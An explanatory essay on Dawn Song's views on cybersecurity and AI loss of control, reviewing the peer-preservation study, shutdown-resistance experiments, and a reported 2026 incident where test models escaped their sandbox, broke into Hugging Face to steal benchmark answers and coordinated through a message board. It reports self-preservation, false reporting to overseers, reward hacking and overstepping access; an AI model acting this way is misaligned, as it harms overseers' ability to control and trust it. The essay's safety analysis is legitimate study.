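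A program might copy a message, one character at a time, into a fixed-size space. Testers can try a million messages and miss the one that makes it write past the end. A proof can rule this out for messages of any length by showing that the first character lands inside the space, and that whenever one character does, either the next one does too or the program stops. A computer checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

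Engineers have done this for real systems, but it took a lot of work. Guo and colleagues cite seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system) whose proofs took tens of person-years. When developers update verified software, they also have to rewrite the proofs. Song thinks the method may become practical because AI could do much of this work.

Song pointed out to Fridman that a proof covers only what someone thought to specify. A developer might prove that a hospital's records system never writes outside its memory but forget to specify that patients can't read each other's files. AI could also draft the specification, but a person would still have to decide whether it was the right one.

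Old software is a bigger obstacle in the near term. Guo and colleagues suggest using AI to translate old programs into languages that prevent many memory flaws. But organisations would still have to install the new versions, and a hospital that takes more than a year to install a patch is unlikely to replace a whole system faster.

A proof also cannot stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. This kind of weakness worried Song most in 2020. Guo and colleagues recommend better education and more research on detecting such attacks, but concede that current defences have difficulty keeping up.

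The method is also hard to apply to AI itself. To prove that a program is correct, someone has to state exactly what it should do, and nobody can state exactly which images show a stop sign. Guo and colleagues found no defences with provable guarantees for systems that combine AI models with ordinary code. As companies build AI agents into their products, they create more software that Song's preferred remedy can't yet protect.

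### Large and near, or catastrophic?

Song ranks cybersecurity high because attacks are common, costly and getting cheaper, which are reasons to expect a lot of harm soon. She did not say in either talk that cyberattacks could kill large numbers of people or bring down a society. A risk can be among the biggest in terms of the harm expected soon without being an extreme risk. For example, thieves could steal many billions of dollars from thousands of companies without causing society to collapse.

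The texts she co-wrote go a little further. Guo and colleagues warn of attacks with "large-scale societal impact", and note that damage to critical infrastructure can spread to other systems. Walden and colleagues imagine attackers timing a data breach to coincide with a disinformation campaign and a disruption of supply chains. Such an attack could become an extreme risk if it cut off power, food or medical care for long enough, but they don't take the scenario that far. They also expect AGI to let attackers run whole campaigns without a human operator. Even then, they treat the AI as the attackers' weapon, so they are warning about misuse rather than loss of control.

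## What does she say about losing control of AI systems?

The most detailed account of loss of control under Song's name is in the 2024 Science paper she wrote with Bengio, Hinton and others. Her own comments come mostly from April 2026 and concern a much smaller problem, AI models that disobeyed instructions in a test.

### The argument in the Science paper

In outline, Bengio and colleagues reason as follows:

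1. Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals and act on their own.
2. Nobody can yet reliably give such a system the goal its developers intend.
3. AI may soon be so good at hacking, manipulation and planning that people can't keep a system with the wrong goal in check.
4. The system could use these abilities to gain influence and to prevent people from intervening.
5. People could then lose control for good, which might end in a large-scale loss of life or human extinction.

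The first two claims are premises about the world as it was in 2024. The other three are forecasts.

The premise about autonomy has become easier to defend. Bengio and colleagues conceded that AI systems had limited autonomy at the time, but developers had quickly adapted OpenAI's GPT-4 to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments. AI agents now work for hours without help on benchmarks that test hacking.

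Two main reasons support the premise about goals. First, training adjusts a system to earn a higher score, called a reward, but the score usually doesn't capture everything the developers want. A system rewarded for high customer ratings, for example, might learn to ask only happy customers for a rating. Second, training data never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue a different goal in a new setting. Someone could also deliberately give a system a harmful goal, in which case misuse would lead to loss of control.

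A system with a wrong goal may also be hard to stop, because most goals are easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has money and influence. It could therefore resist shutdown simply to finish its task, even if it had no fear of death.

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to computer worms, which have long spread and escaped detection. The comparison shows that software can be hard to control, but it is weaker evidence that a loss of control would be permanent, because people have recovered from worms. The argument that it would be permanent depends on AI being far more capable than a worm. Such an AI might copy itself to servers around the world and break into the systems that run banks, media and armies.

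They also describe how people could give up control voluntarily. If AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may feel forced to rely on them and reduce human checks because their competitors will. This route is arguably more plausible because it doesn't require any system to deceive anyone. But handing over control would not lead to extinction unless the systems then did something terrible.

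The three forecasts use "may" and "could" often, with good reason. To take invented figures, if each forecast had an even chance once the earlier ones had come true, the chance of all three coming true would be one in eight. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still think the outcome unlikely, though one in eight would be an enormous risk.

Bengio and colleagues also observed that AI assistants were already speeding up AI development by helping to write programs, collect data and design chips. They saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. Faster progress would leave less time to solve the problem of goals, and they did not know whether technical work could solve it in time.

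### Her reading of the 2026 study

Around 1 April 2026, Song's group reported that AI models sometimes disobey their instructions in order to prevent the shutdown of another model. Yujin Potter was the first author of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. It is a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), though some outlets, including AlgeriaTech in *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety*, wrongly reported that it had appeared in Science.

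Song said she was "very surprised" by the models' behaviour, according to a repost of WIRED's article *AI models lie cheat and steal to protect other models* (2026). She told Fortune's AI editor that her team could not explain it: "We actually do not really know what is the reason" (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*).

Her team listed several possible causes. The models might be playing a role, or repeating patterns from their training data. Safety training might have taught them an idea of harm so broad that it covers deleting a model. Or they might have a real tendency to preserve other models.

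Song argued that the practical implications were the same whatever the cause. That is reasonable advice for a company using these models today, because a false report does the same damage whether or not the model was role-playing. But the cause matters a great deal for forecasting how future models will behave, because developers might easily correct an overly broad idea of harm, while a general tendency to resist shutdown could persist or grow.

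She called the finding "just the tip of the iceberg" and said that researchers needed to study many other kinds of misaligned behaviour. She was predicting behaviour that nobody has yet documented, though Berkeley RDI, her research centre, reported a week later that others had extended the experiments and seen similar misbehaviour in more settings.

Song's main recommendation was "full monitoring and transparency of the models' thinking and behaviors". She used "thinking" to mean the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

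### When one AI supervises another

Companies increasingly use one AI agent to check the work of others, because people can't read everything the agents produce. Song's group thinks the finding matters most in this setting. A supervising model might not report another agent's failures or recommend shutting it down, and the people in charge would then be relying on false reports.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes a serious error in one task out of 100, and that its AI supervisor misses one error in ten. If the supervisor is equally likely to miss any error, only one task in 1,000 contains a serious error that nobody notices. But if it tends to overlook the errors that would lead to the other agent's shutdown, people are least likely to find out about the worst errors.

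Berkeley RDI warned that the problem could grow as models gain lasting memories and build up a history of working together.

Song's remedy of extra monitoring has the same difficulty, because if people can't read everything the agents write, they will probably give some of that monitoring to AI as well. Bengio and colleagues made a related point in 2024, writing that people must learn to make AI safe before they can build more powerful defences out of it.

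### Did the prompts cause the behaviour?

A month before Song's group published, researchers at Google DeepMind had offered a more reassuring explanation of earlier experiments in which models used blackmail and other secret manoeuvres to prevent their shutdown. According to Kahn, the DeepMind team attributed this behaviour largely to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that language, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell to almost nothing. The team also noted that businesses almost never write such prompts.

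Song told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the task or mention protecting another model. This is a good answer to that explanation, and outsiders can check it because her group has published its code. Something else about the test could still have prompted the behaviour.

Unclear instructions are one possible explanation. A separate Google DeepMind investigation, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, examined a test by Palisade Research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted shutdown. The researchers concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first, it no longer resisted.

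Clearer instructions worked better on some models than on others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews a study in which Schlatter and colleagues found that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Most of the results for the other 12 models were evidence against widespread resistance.

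Much of the earlier evidence for self-preservation therefore looks like confusion about which instruction took priority. That explanation fits the 2026 study less well, since protecting another model was not part of the task. But the cause is still unknown, so it's too early to say that the two kinds of behaviour are really different.

### "Model solidarity"

According to theslop-news.pages.dev's *AI models deceive protect their own kind*, Peter Wallich, a researcher who was not involved in the study, told WIRED that the idea of "model solidarity" was "a bit too anthropomorphic". He thought it safer to say that models were doing weird things and that people should try to understand them better.

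This is fairly close to Song's position. Berkeley RDI's newsletter used "peer-preservation" as a label for the behaviour and did not claim that the models were conscious or had genuine intent. But it also stated that models can "spontaneously develop their own goals", which goes further than Song, who has acknowledged that her team doesn't know the cause. A model imitating a story about loyal robots could behave the same way without any lasting goal of its own.

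*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later paper by an outside team, tested the idea of solidarity more directly. The team repeated parts of the study and confirmed the direction of the effect, though not its size. They then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who might lose their job, a case Song had told Kahn would be interesting to study. They found no significant difference between how far the models went to protect people and how far they went to protect other AI models.

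That is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs, although a test of this size could have missed a small difference. The result is still somewhat worrying, because a supervisor that covers up for everyone does its job badly. The team did not identify a cause.

### From a test to a catastrophe

A test like this can show that some current models disobey instructions under certain conditions, but it can show how often they do so in ordinary use only if the test conditions resemble ordinary use. The results can also go out of date quickly. Potter's team retested one model with the same set-up and got different results, possibly because the company that runs the model had changed it.

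*Revisiting the shutdown problem* divides the argument linking such tests to extinction into three claims. The first is that some leading models now resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that, without substantial intervention, some future models will probably do so too. The third is that some of those future models will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

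Song's study is evidence for something close to the first claim, though the models mainly protected others. It also gives some support to the second by showing that the behaviour can appear without anyone asking for it. But when the outside team compared models of different sizes from one family, the larger ones generally showed less of it, so the behaviour won't necessarily get worse as models improve.

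The study provides almost no evidence about the third claim. If a model protects another in a test, that doesn't show that it could defeat determined human opposition, or that it would continue if the result were mass death. This is why Bengio and colleagues needed separate forecasts about abilities and permanence.

### The escape of July 2026

That summer, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark from Song's group, with some of the models' safeguards reduced. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. They got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

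Jingxuan He, Song's co-author, said that models had cheated on ExploitGym before but had always stayed inside the test environment. The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) reported that he called for stricter tests and for "formal guarantees" that AI cannot attack software. Song favours a similar remedy, mathematically proved software.

The incident supports the premise about goals better than any of the shutdown tests. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' hacking skills, but the models pursued a high score by stealing the answers. The incident also shows that an AI system can get past a barrier its developers trusted. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair description if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model forming malicious goals of its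 own.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it, so the loss of control was not permanent. But the incident is relevant to the concern about AI supervisors. *Peer preservation in LLMs* notes that the agents had set up a message board and taken unauthorised actions to help one another. Agents that cooperate in this way would be harder to supervise, even if none of them was trying to prevent a shutdown.

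### Superintelligence and AI that improves itself

In her comments to Kahn, Song talked about monitoring and unexplained behaviour, and did not mention extinction or superintelligence. The strongest position she has endorsed on self-improving AI is still the ban proposed in the 2024 Beijing statement. Her World Economic Forum article with Walden and Chua discusses AGI, but as a tool for attackers and defenders.

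Song's centre, Berkeley RDI, came closer to connecting the 2026 study with the larger argument about losing control of AI. It wrote in its April newsletter that preventing this kind of misbehaviour will be "central to keeping humans in control" as AI systems gain more autonomy and take on longer tasks. Song did not sign the newsletter, and it does not predict that people will lose that control.
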